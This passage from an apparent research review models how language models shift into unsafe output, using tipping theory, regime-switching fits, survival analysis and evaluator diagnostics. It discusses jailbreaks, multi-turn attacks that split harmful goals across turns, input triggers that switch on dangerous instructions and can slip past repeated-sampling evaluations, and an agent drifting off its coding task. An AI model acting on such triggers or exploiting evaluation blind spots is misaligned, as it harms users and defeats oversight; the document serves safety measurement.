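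*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) comes closer to a diffusion model. Carson and Reisizadeh recorded the final-layer state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight models, for roughly 40,000 transitions. They reduced each state to 40 directions that account for about half of the variance. A single linear rule for predicting the next state explained 51% of the variance, and its errors fell into several clusters. Carson and Reisizadeh concluded that one drift with one kind of noise doesn't describe the data.

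They replaced it with a switching model that has four regimes, each with its own linear drift and noise, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. It explained 68% of the variance on held-out traces according to the paper's text, or 74% according to a table. A one-regime model in the same 40 directions explained 58%. The fitted dynamics carried over fairly well to other tasks with the same model, but poorly to other model families. A version trained on Llama-2-70B explained 73% of the variance on its own task, 48% on the same task with Mistral-7B, and 28% in one case where both the model and the task were different.

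A model can predict the next sentence's state well and still give an inaccurate escape rate, because a rare unsafe turn could depend on the half of the variance that the projection discards. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed small transitions before fitting, although a diffusion model is built from small changes. In a standard switching model, the chance of changing regime is the same wherever the state is within the current regime, so there is no barrier to climb. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version in which switching can depend on the state. This version would suit a severity model better, because a text close to the ridge should be more likely to cross it.

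In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to pairs of ordinary and reasoning-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested for memory. In the reasoning models, the two-step transition probabilities between regimes matched the square of the one-step matrix more closely than in randomly shuffled sequences. A chain in which each regime depends only on the previous one also usually scored better on a statistical criterion than a chain that depends on the previous two. Both results are encouraging, but the algorithm that assigned the regimes already assumes that each depends only on the previous one. The criterion also penalizes extra parameters, and with five regimes the longer memory needs 100 transition probabilities instead of 20.

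On average, the reasoning models had a 0.77 to 0.82 probability of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next. A typical stay therefore lasts only four to six sentences, so the regimes look more like stages of solving a problem than like the long-lived valleys of escape rate theory. They do contain some information about whether an answer to a reasoning problem will be right. Harrasse and colleagues used them to help choose the most promising of four partial answers. This method beat ordinary majority voting in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.5 percentage points over all 12. Nobody has shown that the same regimes predict unsafe text.

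The fitted example that looks most like a double well comes from a second experiment by Carson and Reisizadeh. They inserted misinformation at chosen steps into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and measured how strongly each model endorsed the false claim. The scores clustered near 0 and 1 and moved abruptly between them. A three-regime model predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of traces for Llama and 85% for Gemma, but its simulations reproduced the rapid shifts only when they included the effect of the inserted prompts. The misinformation caused the shifts, so the experiment gives little information about how often sampling noise alone would cause them.

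## Telling noise-driven escapes from deterministic tipping

A conversation that suddenly turns unsafe can look the same whether an unlucky sampling draw or a misleading message caused the change. The cause matters for forecasting because escape rate theory covers only transitions caused by noise. If a model would have turned unsafe without any randomness, there is no barrier to measure, and lowering the sampling temperature won't help.

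### Three kinds of tipping

Climate scientists face the same problem when they try to explain past jumps between climate states. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push a system out of a stable state. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slow change in outside conditions removes the stable state. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state survives but moves faster than the system can follow.

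All three can happen in the double well. Noise can carry the bead over the ridge, as before. Now add a constant push $\varphi$ to the right, so that without noise the bead moves according to

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q - q^3 + \varphi.$$

The left valley gets shallower as the push $\varphi$ grows and disappears at about 0.385, after which the bead rolls to the right even without noise. Rate-induced tipping can happen without the push if the whole landscape slides to the left. The bead trails behind the valley floor, and the ridge overtakes it if the landscape moves faster than 0.385 per unit of time. The two thresholds are equal because a steady slide acts on the bead like a constant push.

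The mechanisms also combine. At $\varphi = 0.2$ the left valley still exists, but its barrier has fallen from 0.25 to 0.08. With noise of $D = 0.01$, this makes escape about 20 million times more frequent, so the bead will often leave long before the valley disappears. Noise can also matter when conditions change quickly. In *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple climate model that tips if one parameter changes faster than about 0.175. At a rate of 0.16, the model tipped only when they added weak noise.

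In text generation, the noise comes from sampling. The slow change comes from the growing context, because each new sentence shifts the logits and may eventually give an unsafe continuation the top score. The fast change would be an abrupt shift in the input, such as when a user switches topics or pastes in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

The comparison with rate-induced tipping is loose, because that type requires a lag and a language model recomputes its scores from the whole context at every token. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a fourth type that may fit better, shock-induced tipping, in which one large disturbance, such as a huge wildfire in a forest, moves a system directly into another state. A model could still show a kind of lag if its earlier replies kept it on its previous course. Reaching a harmful request in two turns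 would then be riskier than reaching it in ten. Testers who escalate their requests gradually are looking for the opposite effect, in which the slower approach is riskier.

### The case for deterministic tipping

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, point out that models shift to harmful, misleading or repetitive text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choices. They correctly conclude that sampling can't cause all such shifts. But this doesn't show what causes the rare failures of a model whose greedy responses are safe, which are the failures escape rate theory is supposed to predict.

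Their explanation centers on attention, the part of the network that combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to one. They represent desirable output by a vector $B$, the average internal state of the network over several desirable phrases, and undesirable output by a similar vector $D$. If $r$ is the network's current internal state, the projected gap is

$$x = r\cdot(D-B).$$

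The dot product of two vectors is larger when they point the same way and when they are longer. Negative $x$ favors desirable output, positive $x$ favors undesirable output, and the model tips at $x = 0$. The number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one is $n^*$.

*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives an example with a single attention head. The prompt is $A = (0.383, -0.321)$, and the outputs are $B = (0.82, 0)$ and $D = (0.866, 0.5)$. As desirable outputs accumulate, they take attention away from the prompt. The last column of the table shows what happens if the head samples between $B$ and $D$ at a temperature of 0.01 instead of always taking the better match.

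| Desirable outputs so far | Attention on the prompt | Projected gap $x$ | Chance that the next output is undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.143 | 0.00006% |
| 1 | 41% | −0.037 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 26% | −0.009 | 29% |
| 3 | 19% | +0.004 | 59% |

Under greedy decoding, the head produces exactly three desirable outputs and then tips. The formula

$$n^* = \frac{A\cdot(B-D)}{B\cdot(D-B)}\,e^{B\cdot(A-B)}$$

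gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3. With sampling, about 31% of runs tip earlier. In this example, $-x$ is the logit gap between $B$ and $D$, so noise-driven and deterministic tipping are two consequences of the same shrinking barrier. The constant hazard of the double well would be a poor description of either.

Delayed tipping requires $B\cdot D$ to be larger than $B\cdot B$, so that each desirable output increases the pull toward undesirable ones. No vector of the same length as $B$ has a larger dot product with $B$ than $B$ itself, so $D$ has to be longer than $B$, as it is in the example. In a real model, the lengths of the average vectors may depend on incidental features of the phrases a researcher chose.

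Johnson and Huo first derived the formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). It is exact for a simplified attention head on its own. In that case the prompt and training fix every vector in advance, so Johnson and Huo describe the tipping point as "hard-wired" from the start of the response. Huo and Johnson's 2026 paper extends the calculation to many layers, each of which delays tipping by adding back some of the prompt.

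*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) also tests a more realistic block with ten attention heads and the other usual components. In 50 versions with different random weights, the block tipped after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for attention alone. The formula therefore holds up under some added complexity, but the experiment used the same kind of toy vectors and no trained weights.

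### The test on seven models

Huo and Johnson tested seven open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model three loaded questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each question, they wrote six desirable and six undesirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", and averaged the internal states in the second-to-last layer. They then added one greedily chosen token to the question, computed $x$, and predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed. The prediction was right in 19 of 21 cases, excluding a factual control question about the capital of France.

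Coin flips would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting at least 19 of the 21 cases right, but they are too weak a comparison because most cases were immediate. In an earlier version of the test with six models, Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, found that always guessing "immediate" was right in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 16 for the formula. Guessing with that 72% accuracy would get at least 19 of 21 right about 4% of the time. The 4% figure assumes that the cases are independent, although they share three questions and three model families.

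Another problem is that the prediction and the observation agree on immediate cases almost by definition. The formula predicts immediate tipping if $x$ is zero or positive after the first greedy token. In the six-model paper, the observed tipping point is the first step at which the same projection of the internal state is zero or positive. The informative cases are the delayed ones, and the six-model version had only about five.

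A separate check avoids this problem. A language model and human readers labeled the sentences that the six smaller models wrote, and the labels agreed with the internal measurement in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which shares most of its words with the undesirable phrase. The labels also counted off-topic and degenerate text as undesirable. Small models produce a lot of this under greedy decoding, including the repetition loops that Farid studied. Success on these cases may therefore be weak evidence about harmful advice.

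The choice of phrases also adds uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases on each side, the interval for the gap often included zero, so other phrases might have reversed the prediction. For the questions about the Earth and vaccines, the gap had the same sign in all six models, which supports the method.

None of the seven models had received the safety training given to current chatbots. That training could make desirable output stable or move the tipping point far beyond the end of a response. The test also doesn't establish that the formula can forecast a first-passage time, because the 19 correct answers are only two-way labels, and "delayed" is correct whether the model tips after two tokens or 200.

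### Tipping as the context grows

In *Fusion-fission forecasts*, Johnson and Huo also analyzed 207,443 real chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm, to find what predicts an undesirable reply. The strongest predictor was the share of earlier content that was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7), followed by an undesirable user message just before the reply (2.7). The length of the conversation made almost no difference (1.04).

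The result fits the idea that undesirable content makes further undesirable content more likely, and it counts against the idea that length alone makes conversations dangerous. But the analysis uses message labels, not internal states, so it doesn't test the projected gap. Differences between conversations could also produce the main effect. Suppose half the conversations have a constant 1% risk of an undesirable reply at each turn, and the other half have a constant 20% risk. A conversation with many undesirable replies is then probably one of the riskier ones, so its history predicts the next reply even though its risk never rises.

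A shuffling test partly addresses this objection. When Johnson and Huo shuffled the labels within each conversation, undesirable replies followed one another less often than in the original order. The correlation between consecutive replies was 0.09 in the original order and −0.07 after shuffling. A risk that stays constant throughout each conversation can't explain this difference, but a change of topic halfway through could.

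Clearer evidence comes from experiments that control the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers from an unusual persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability that its next answer would match. They model the log odds as a starting value plus evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples $N$:

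$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

With illustrative values of $a=-6$, $b=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of a matching answer is 5% after 9 examples, 27% after 25, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Greedy decoding would switch answers at 36 examples, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a smooth S-shaped curve.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their fitted equation on strengths of activation steering (a direct change to the network's internal state) that they had left out of the fit. For five personas, the predicted probabilities and the model's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. This supports context-driven tipping more strongly than a two-way label would, because the equation predicts probabilities. However, the outcome was a single "yes" or "no" token, and the examples all pushed in the same direction, which users' messages usually don't.

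### When temperature is more than noise

Johnson and Huo wrote in 2025 that sampling "simply broadens this transition", but a later experiment by the same group found a more complicated effect. In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), Johnson, Huo and Li generated 12,000 continuations with 11 models and classified them by how their sentences repeated. At low temperature, most continuations froze, cycled or kept returning to the same sentences. Complex or noisy text became the majority at temperatures between 0.43 and 0.56, depending on the model, and made up 93% of continuations on average at a temperature of 1.

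They emphasize that the entropy, a measure of disorder, rises until the two groups are equally common and then falls. This isn't very surprising, because they compute the entropy of a two-way split, which is always highest at 50–50. The noisy group can contain a huge variety of texts, so the fall doesn't mean the writing becomes more orderly.

The results for individual prompts are harder to reconcile with the idea that temperature simply adds noise. For one prompt to Llama 3.1 70B, frozen text was the most common kind of output at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8. Word statistics showed more order in this range than near zero temperature, so a moderate amount of randomness made the model repeat itself. In a separate temperature sweep, *Fusion-fission forecasts* found frozen text from the same model at 0.3 and 0.4, but more varied text at 0.2 and 0.5.

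Sampled tokens feed back into the context, so over a long response the temperature affects which contexts the model encounters, and those contexts have different logits. The low-temperature law still holds because it compares fixed responses, but a line fitted to rates measured at different temperatures may combine two kinds of text with different risks.

Johnson and colleagues studied repetition in models without chat training, so a chatbot may change at other temperatures or not at all. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports another case, this time in refusals, where more noise didn't mean more risk. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label varied between seeds rose from 5% under greedy decoding to 24% at temperature 1. Yet full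 compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3%. Larsen suggests that the text may have become too incoherent to answer the request.

### Triggers in the input

Some unsafe behavior is switched on by a feature of the input, called a trigger. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 90% of responses to prompts that contain a certain phrase and essentially never otherwise. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the phrase, the overall rate is the product of the two, or nine in a million. The rate is low because the trigger is rare, even though the risk is high when the trigger is present, so the behavior can be mistaken for a rare escape.

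Treating the unsafe answer as a barrier crossing would underestimate its rate at a temperature of 0.5 by a factor of more than 100,000. With a rate of nine in a million at a temperature of 1, the Arrhenius law with a prefactor of 1 gives a barrier of 11.6 and predicts a rate of about $8\times10^{-11}$ at 0.5. The true rate would rise slightly, to about ten in a million, because the unsafe answer is the more likely one when the phrase is present.

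Repeatedly sampling the same prompts can also miss a trigger entirely. If a trigger phrase appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, an evaluator who draws 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of never including it, whereas a million different prompts, with one response to each, would include it about ten times. The rate of unsafe responses also depends on how often users type the phrase, so it can rise overnight if someone publishes the phrase, without any change to the model.

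A trigger may lower the barrier without removing it. If it reduces a logit gap from 12 to 3, the risk of an unsafe response at a temperature of 1 rises from six in a million to 4.7%. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, those prompts produce nearly 90% of unsafe responses, but each of these responses still depends on sampling noise. If the model has to write the trigger phrase itself, how often the phrase appears also depends on sampling noise. The user messages in Johnson and Huo's conversation data have an odds ratio of 2.7, so they look more like partial triggers than like triggers that remove the barrier.

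### A diagnostic procedure

An evaluator who finds an unsafe response can test for these mechanisms by decoding greedily several times from the exact prompt and earlier conversation. If every response is unsafe, the failure can occur without noise. If every response is safe, the failure probably requires noise or a different input. In a long conversation, recording the logit gap between the safe choice and its unsafe alternative at each turn also helps. A steady decline suggests that the growing context is removing the safe state, even if no response has turned unsafe yet.

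In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, got different labels across five greedy runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. Inconsistent judging is the cause when identical texts get different labels, but if the texts differ, two tokens probably had nearly equal logits, and the model is close to a tipping point.

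The evaluator can next sample at several temperatures without truncation, counting incoherent responses separately. If the rate of unsafe responses falls steeply as the temperature falls, that suggests noise-driven escape. If it rises toward 100% as the temperature falls, that suggests the greedy response is unsafe. If the prompts come from a mixture and the rate hardly changes, the likely cause is a trigger in some of the prompts. A rate that goes up and down suggests that the model produces different kinds of text at different temperatures, so the evaluator shouldn't extrapolate from one temperature to another.

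The next step is to cut the unsafe response at several points and estimate the committor at each one from a few hundred continuations sampled at the original temperature. The table shows three invented patterns for a response that turned unsafe shortly after token 101.

| Cut at token 0 | Token 50 | Token 100 | Token 101 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95% | One unlucky token |
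| 0.1% | 6% | 35% | 37% | A gradual build-up |
| 93% | 94% | 95% | 95% | The prompt |

A gradual build-up can come from a series of unlucky draws or from a context that becomes riskier as it grows, whatever the model writes. To tell which, the evaluator can replace the model's earlier sentences with other safe text of the same length and sample again. The growing context is responsible if the risk stays high, whereas a drop means that the particular sentences mattered.

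Finally, the evaluator can vary the prompt by rephrasing it, removing one part at a time, and leaving out earlier messages. If the rate stays about the same across many rephrasings, it depends on the request rather than the wording, and a barrier estimate may be useful. If one phrase switches the behavior on and off, the evaluator needs to know how often that phrase appears across users' prompts. To test whether the behavior depends on how quickly the conversation builds to the request, the evaluator can reach the same final request in two turns and in ten, adding neutral turns to the short version so that both conversations have the same length.

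## Measuring how the risk changes over tokens and turns

If the hazard is constant, one number is enough to calculate the risk for a text of any length. In real conversations the hazard may change from step to step, because the context grows, users change the subject and some decisions come early. Evaluators who want to know how long a model stays safe therefore have to measure when escapes happen as well as how many there are. The methods come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

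### Recording first-passage times

The evaluator runs many conversations and records the turn at which each one first becomes unsafe. Some conversations stop before that happens, perhaps because the user leaves or the test reaches its limit. Statisticians call these observations censored, because their first-passage times are known only to be later than the last turn observed.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses the censored conversations for as long as they last. If $n_t$ conversations are still running and safe at the start of turn $t$, and $d_t$ of them turn unsafe during it, the estimated hazard is $d_t/n_t$. The estimated share still safe after turn $t$ is

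$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{u\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{n_u}\right).$$

Here is an invented test with 1,000 conversations:

| Turn | Running and safe at the start | Turned unsafe | Hazard | Stopped while safe | Estimated share still safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 80 | 98.0% |
| 2 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 91 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 192 | 96.0% |
| 4 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 594 (end of test) | 95.1% |

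The risk over four turns is 4.9%. Counting every stopped conversation as safe gives 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%, which is too low because many of these conversations never reached the later turns. Excluding conversations that stopped early gives 43 in 637, or 6.8%, which is too high because it discards their safe turns.

The treatment of unfinished attempts also affects measurements of AI ability. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, measures the length of each task by timing people on it. It excluded failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR notes that its measured task lengths would have been longer if it had treated a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that.

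The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that conversations stop for reasons unrelated to their risk. If users tend to leave when a chatbot becomes hostile, the conversations that remain are safer than the ones that stopped, and the estimate is too low. A response that reaches its natural end needs separate consideration, because it can no longer turn unsafe. In the example, 4.9% is the estimated risk for a conversation that lasts four turns. If the users ended the conversations themselves, 4.3% is the share of actual conversations that turned unsafe within four turns.

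### Testing for a constant hazard

A regression can show whether the hazard depends on time or on other features of the conversation. The usual form is

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+\beta\cdot x_i,$$

where $h_i(t)$ is the hazard of conversation $i$ at turn $t$ and $x_i$ lists its features, such as the topic or the system prompt. Each turn has its own baseline $\alpha_t$. To test for a constant hazard, the evaluator fits the model again with a single $\alpha$ for all turns and checks how much worse it explains the data.

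If the hazard in the example were constant, 43 escapes in 3,300 turns would put it at about 1.3% per turn. A likelihood-ratio test of this single rate against four separate rates gives a p-value of 0.17, so the data don't rule out a constant hazard, even though the first turn looks twice as risky. An evaluator who had decided in advance to compare the first turn with all the later ones would get a p-value of 0.025 from the same counts. Choosing the comparison in advance makes a change easier to detect, but detecting even a large change takes dozens of escapes.

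The mechanisms in earlier sections predict different curves. The four patterns below all have a 1% risk over the first 10 turns.

| Hazard | Logarithm of the share still safe | Possible cause | Escaped by turn 100 | Escaped by turn 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1% per turn | Straight line | A fixed barrier | 9.6% | 63% |
| Front-loaded: 0.9% at turn 1, then 0.01% | Sudden drop, then a gentle line | Most of the risk lies in the first reply | 1.9% | 10% |
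| Rising in proportion to the turn number | Bends downward | The context increasingly favors unsafe text | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| Halving every turn | Becomes flat | The barrier grows with every safe turn | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A ten-turn test that reports only the total number of escapes can't distinguish these patterns. If there are only a few escapes, even their exact times may not be enough. To measure the risk at turn 1,000, an evaluator has to run some conversations that long or start new ones from realistic long contexts.

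### When the hazard falls because conversations differ

The average hazard can fall even when no individual conversation becomes safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 0.01 per turn and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.00001. The high-risk conversations become unsafe faster, so the low-risk ones make up a growing share of those that are still safe.

| Turn | Risky share of the conversations still safe | Pooled hazard |
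|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.0027 |
| 300 | 4.7% | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00001 |

The pooled hazard falls more than 60-fold by turn 500, although no individual conversation has become safer. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that long conversations are harmless, or that a model settles into safe behavior. A risky conversation that reaches turn 500 still has a 1% chance of becoming unsafe on the next turn.

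Running the same prompt repeatedly can reveal the mixture. Here, 32% of conversations escape within 100 turns. Two independent runs from the same starting prompt would both escape about 10% of the time if every conversation had the same falling hazard, but they both escape about 20% of the time in the mixture, because a prompt that fails once probably belongs to the risky half. The evaluator should therefore run each prompt several times and estimate the hazard separately for each prompt or type of prompt. These differences between prompts also affect the total risk of a deployment.

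### Loops that become harder to leave

Repetition loops are a clear case of a hazard that really does fall with time. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, and the model then assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. In Farid's analysis, $r_c$ is the probability of leaving the loop during cycle $c$. The model has a nonzero chance of never leaving exactly when the sum of all the $r_c$ is finite (provided that no $r_c$ equals 1).

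Farid's Propositions 2 and 3 apply this to three ways in which the gap could grow:

| Smallest gap in cycle $c$ | Result in an endless generation |
|---|---|
| Grows at least linearly, $\Delta_c\ge\Delta_1+b(c-1)$ | The model may stay in the loop forever at any temperature |
| Grows logarithmically, $\Delta_c=\Delta_1+\gamma\ln c$ | The model may stay forever if $T<\gamma$, but certainly leaves if $T\ge\gamma$ |
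| Levels off at $\Delta_\infty$ | The model certainly leaves, after an average number of cycles that grows like $e^{\Delta_\infty/T}$ at low temperature |

With linear growth, the escape probabilities shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, so their sum is finite. Proposition 2 uses this to show that the probability of never escaping is at least

$$1-\frac{k(|V|-1)\,e^{-\Delta_1/T}}{1-e^{-b/T}}$$

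whenever this number is positive, where $k$ is the length of the loop in tokens and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The bound is weak. For a 22-token loop and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is positive only if the first gap is at least 14 times the temperature.

The logarithmic case in Proposition 3 has a threshold because the Arrhenius factor $e^{-\Delta_c/T}$ is proportional to $c^{-\gamma/T}$. The sum of these terms is finite if $\gamma/T$ is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. When $\gamma/T$ is less than 1, the probability of staying for $N$ cycles falls roughly like $\exp(-\text{constant}\times N^{1-\gamma/T})$, which is slower than an exponential. If $\gamma=0.5$ and $T=1$, the exponent grows in magnitude with the square root of $N$.

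The measured gaps rise quickly at first. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, the rise from 0.36 to 3.63 makes the Arrhenius factor for the exit with the smallest gap about 700 times smaller. In Pythia-160M, the median rose from 0.47 in the second cycle to 2.77 by the tenth.

Part of this increase could come from comparing different loops. Farid's runs were 320 tokens long, so only loops of 16 tokens or fewer could complete 20 cycles, and the typical loop was longer. But the gap also grew within individual loops. It was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second for all 36 GPT-2 loops compared, and for 35 of the 37 Pythia-160M loops.

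The growth doesn't continue indefinitely. A curve that levels off described 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia loops better than a linear or logarithmic one. The third row of the table is therefore the most realistic for these models, and no loop is truly permanent. Once the gap has leveled off, the chance of staying for $N$ cycles is about $\exp(-Nm\,e^{-\Delta_\infty/T})$, where $m$ is the number of cheapest exits. Setting this to one half gives the temperature at which half the runs are still in the loop:

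$$T_{1/2}(N)\approx\frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}.$$

Farid calculated that the median of this temperature falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles in GPT-2, and from 0.62 to 0.37 in Pythia-160M. The formula matches both declines to within 0.02. Any claim that a model stays in some state below a certain temperature therefore has to specify a length. The same is true for safe behavior, because a temperature that keeps nearly all short replies safe may not be low enough for long ones.

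Farid also found that raising the temperature after a loop has formed doesn't undo the repetition. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's outputs ended in a loop. Raising the temperature whenever a program detected a loop reduced that share to 6%, but 94% of the outputs were still repetitive, because the repeated text remained in the context. Lowering the temperature after a conversation has begun to turn hostile could similarly fail, because the hostile text would remain in the context.

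### Does safe behavior strengthen or erode?

Safe replies could reinforce themselves as loops do. If a model's own safe replies act like the persona examples in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, each one should make an unsafe reply less likely on the next turn. With the illustrative values from their equation in the previous section ($b=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$), a small hazard at turn $N$ would be roughly proportional to $e^{-\sqrt N}$. The total risk over an endless conversation would then be only about 4.5 times the risk at the first turn.

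This extrapolates from an experiment with planted examples and one-word answers. In a real conversation, the user writes half the text and may be pushing the other way. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) studies models that accept both images and text, and describes how attackers can divide a harmful goal among several harmless-looking turns. One model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56 out of 100 for safety on single-turn tests and 25 on multi-turn tests. After it was trained on attacks that adapted to its replies, its scores rose to 88 and 65, and its remaining failures came later in the conversation.

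A longer conversation has more chances to fail even if the hazard is constant, and the multi-turn attacks also differed from the single-turn ones. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores therefore doesn't prove that safe behavior weakens over time. In Johnson and Huo's analysis of real conversations, earlier content predicted undesirable replies much better than length did. Most plausibly, safe text helps keep a conversation safe and unsafe text does the opposite, so the hazard could rise or fall.

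### Decisions made in a few tokens

Risk can also change within a single reply. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) describes a version of Anthropic's Claude that, while operating a computer, stopped coding and began to look at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. The paper's theory explains why such changes can be sudden. It treats a model's output as a mixture of modes, such as safe and harmful responses, each with its own probability.

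The theory describes what happens when an evaluator cuts a harmful response at different points and resamples the rest, as in the diagnostic procedure from the previous section. If the cut is late, the new version will usually be harmful too. If it is very early, the model returns to its normal mix of responses, which may be almost entirely safe. The critical window is the text between these points, where the outcome is decided.

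The theorem makes this precise using total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never produce the same text. Let $B$ be a group of modes and $A$ a smaller group within it. Suppose that at some cut, the openings from $A$ and $B$ are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, while those from $B$ and from all other modes are at least $1-\varepsilon^2$ apart. If the model then completes an opening from $A$, the distribution of the result differs from that of $B$ by at most

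$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $W$ is the total probability of the modes outside $B$ divided by that of $B$.

The factor $W$ is large for rare failures. If $A$ and $B$ are both the harmful mode and its probability is one in a million, $W$ is about a million. The theorem then gives a useful guarantee only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about one in a million. An opening therefore has to be almost impossible in safe responses before the theorem guarantees that its continuations will be harmful.

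For jailbreaks, Li and colleagues assume that safe responses always begin with some form of refusal, so a few tokens are enough to separate the safe and unsafe modes. This agrees with Kavumba and colleagues' benchmark, where the first sentence was usually the unsafe one. For an agent, the window can come much later, when it departs from its task. Li and colleagues argue that training a model on examples that start harmfully and then correct themselves makes the modes overlap again, so that a bad opening no longer determines the rest of the response.

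A critical window can still be fairly long. Another of their examples treats solving a math problem as a random walk in which a strong solver steps forward with probability $0.5+\delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5-\delta$. An observer can tell which solver is at work after about $\ln(2/\varepsilon^2)/(2\delta^2)$ steps, regardless of the solution's length. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 500 steps, which is short for a text of 100,000 tokens but longer than many chatbot replies.

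The first-passage time can come well after the critical window. In the phishing example from an earlier section, the model agreed to help within 10 tokens, but the monitor didn't flag anything until token 45. A graph of the hazard would show the risk near token 45, even if the decision came at the start. A developer can use the hazard to see when harmful text appears, but needs to regenerate the response from different cut points to find where to intervene.

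### Survival studies of conversations

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to nine language models. They asked each model questions from 39 academic subjects, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and then challenged that answer up to eight times. The challenges included misleading claims, emotional appeals and rude remarks. An escape in this study is the first time a model abandons its correct answer, which is inconsistent but not necessarily dangerous.

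Li and colleagues used numerical representations of the text to measure how much the user's prompts changed in meaning from one turn to the next. A large jump between two consecutive prompts was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o in one statistical model. But cumulative drift, the total change over the conversation, appeared to be protective. The researchers suggest that language models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

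The results on cumulative drift are hard to reconcile. Conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group, yet the regressions link higher drift to lower risk. One of the regressions uses a single summary per conversation. Longer conversations have more turns over which to accumulate drift, so in that regression longer survival may have caused the higher drift, rather than the other way around. Another regression avoids this problem by comparing conversations turn by turn. But the follow-ups came from only eight kinds of prompts, so a jump in meaning may just mark a switch to a more persuasive kind.

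One of their statistical models, an accelerated failure time model, describes how each feature stretches or shortens the time to failure. According to the paper, such models predict the later rounds much better than the standard Cox regression, in which each feature multiplies the hazard. The evidence for this is doubtful. One version has a prediction error of 0.000 at round 8, which would require near-certainty about every conversation, including the 52 of 140 test conversations that had not failed by then. The calculation may have excluded those 52 or counted them as failures.

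Li and colleagues also used a fitted model to warn of failures. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of failing conversations, typically two turns ahead. It also raised a false alert in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct. The system is useful when most conversations fail, as they did in the test. If only one conversation in 1,000 failed, it would produce about 250 false alerts for each correct one.

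### A survival study of agents

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used a much larger sample. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward and stop, or continue toward a larger one. They ran this game 84,540 times with eight models at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an early claim as a failure and treated runs that lasted all 20 steps as censored.

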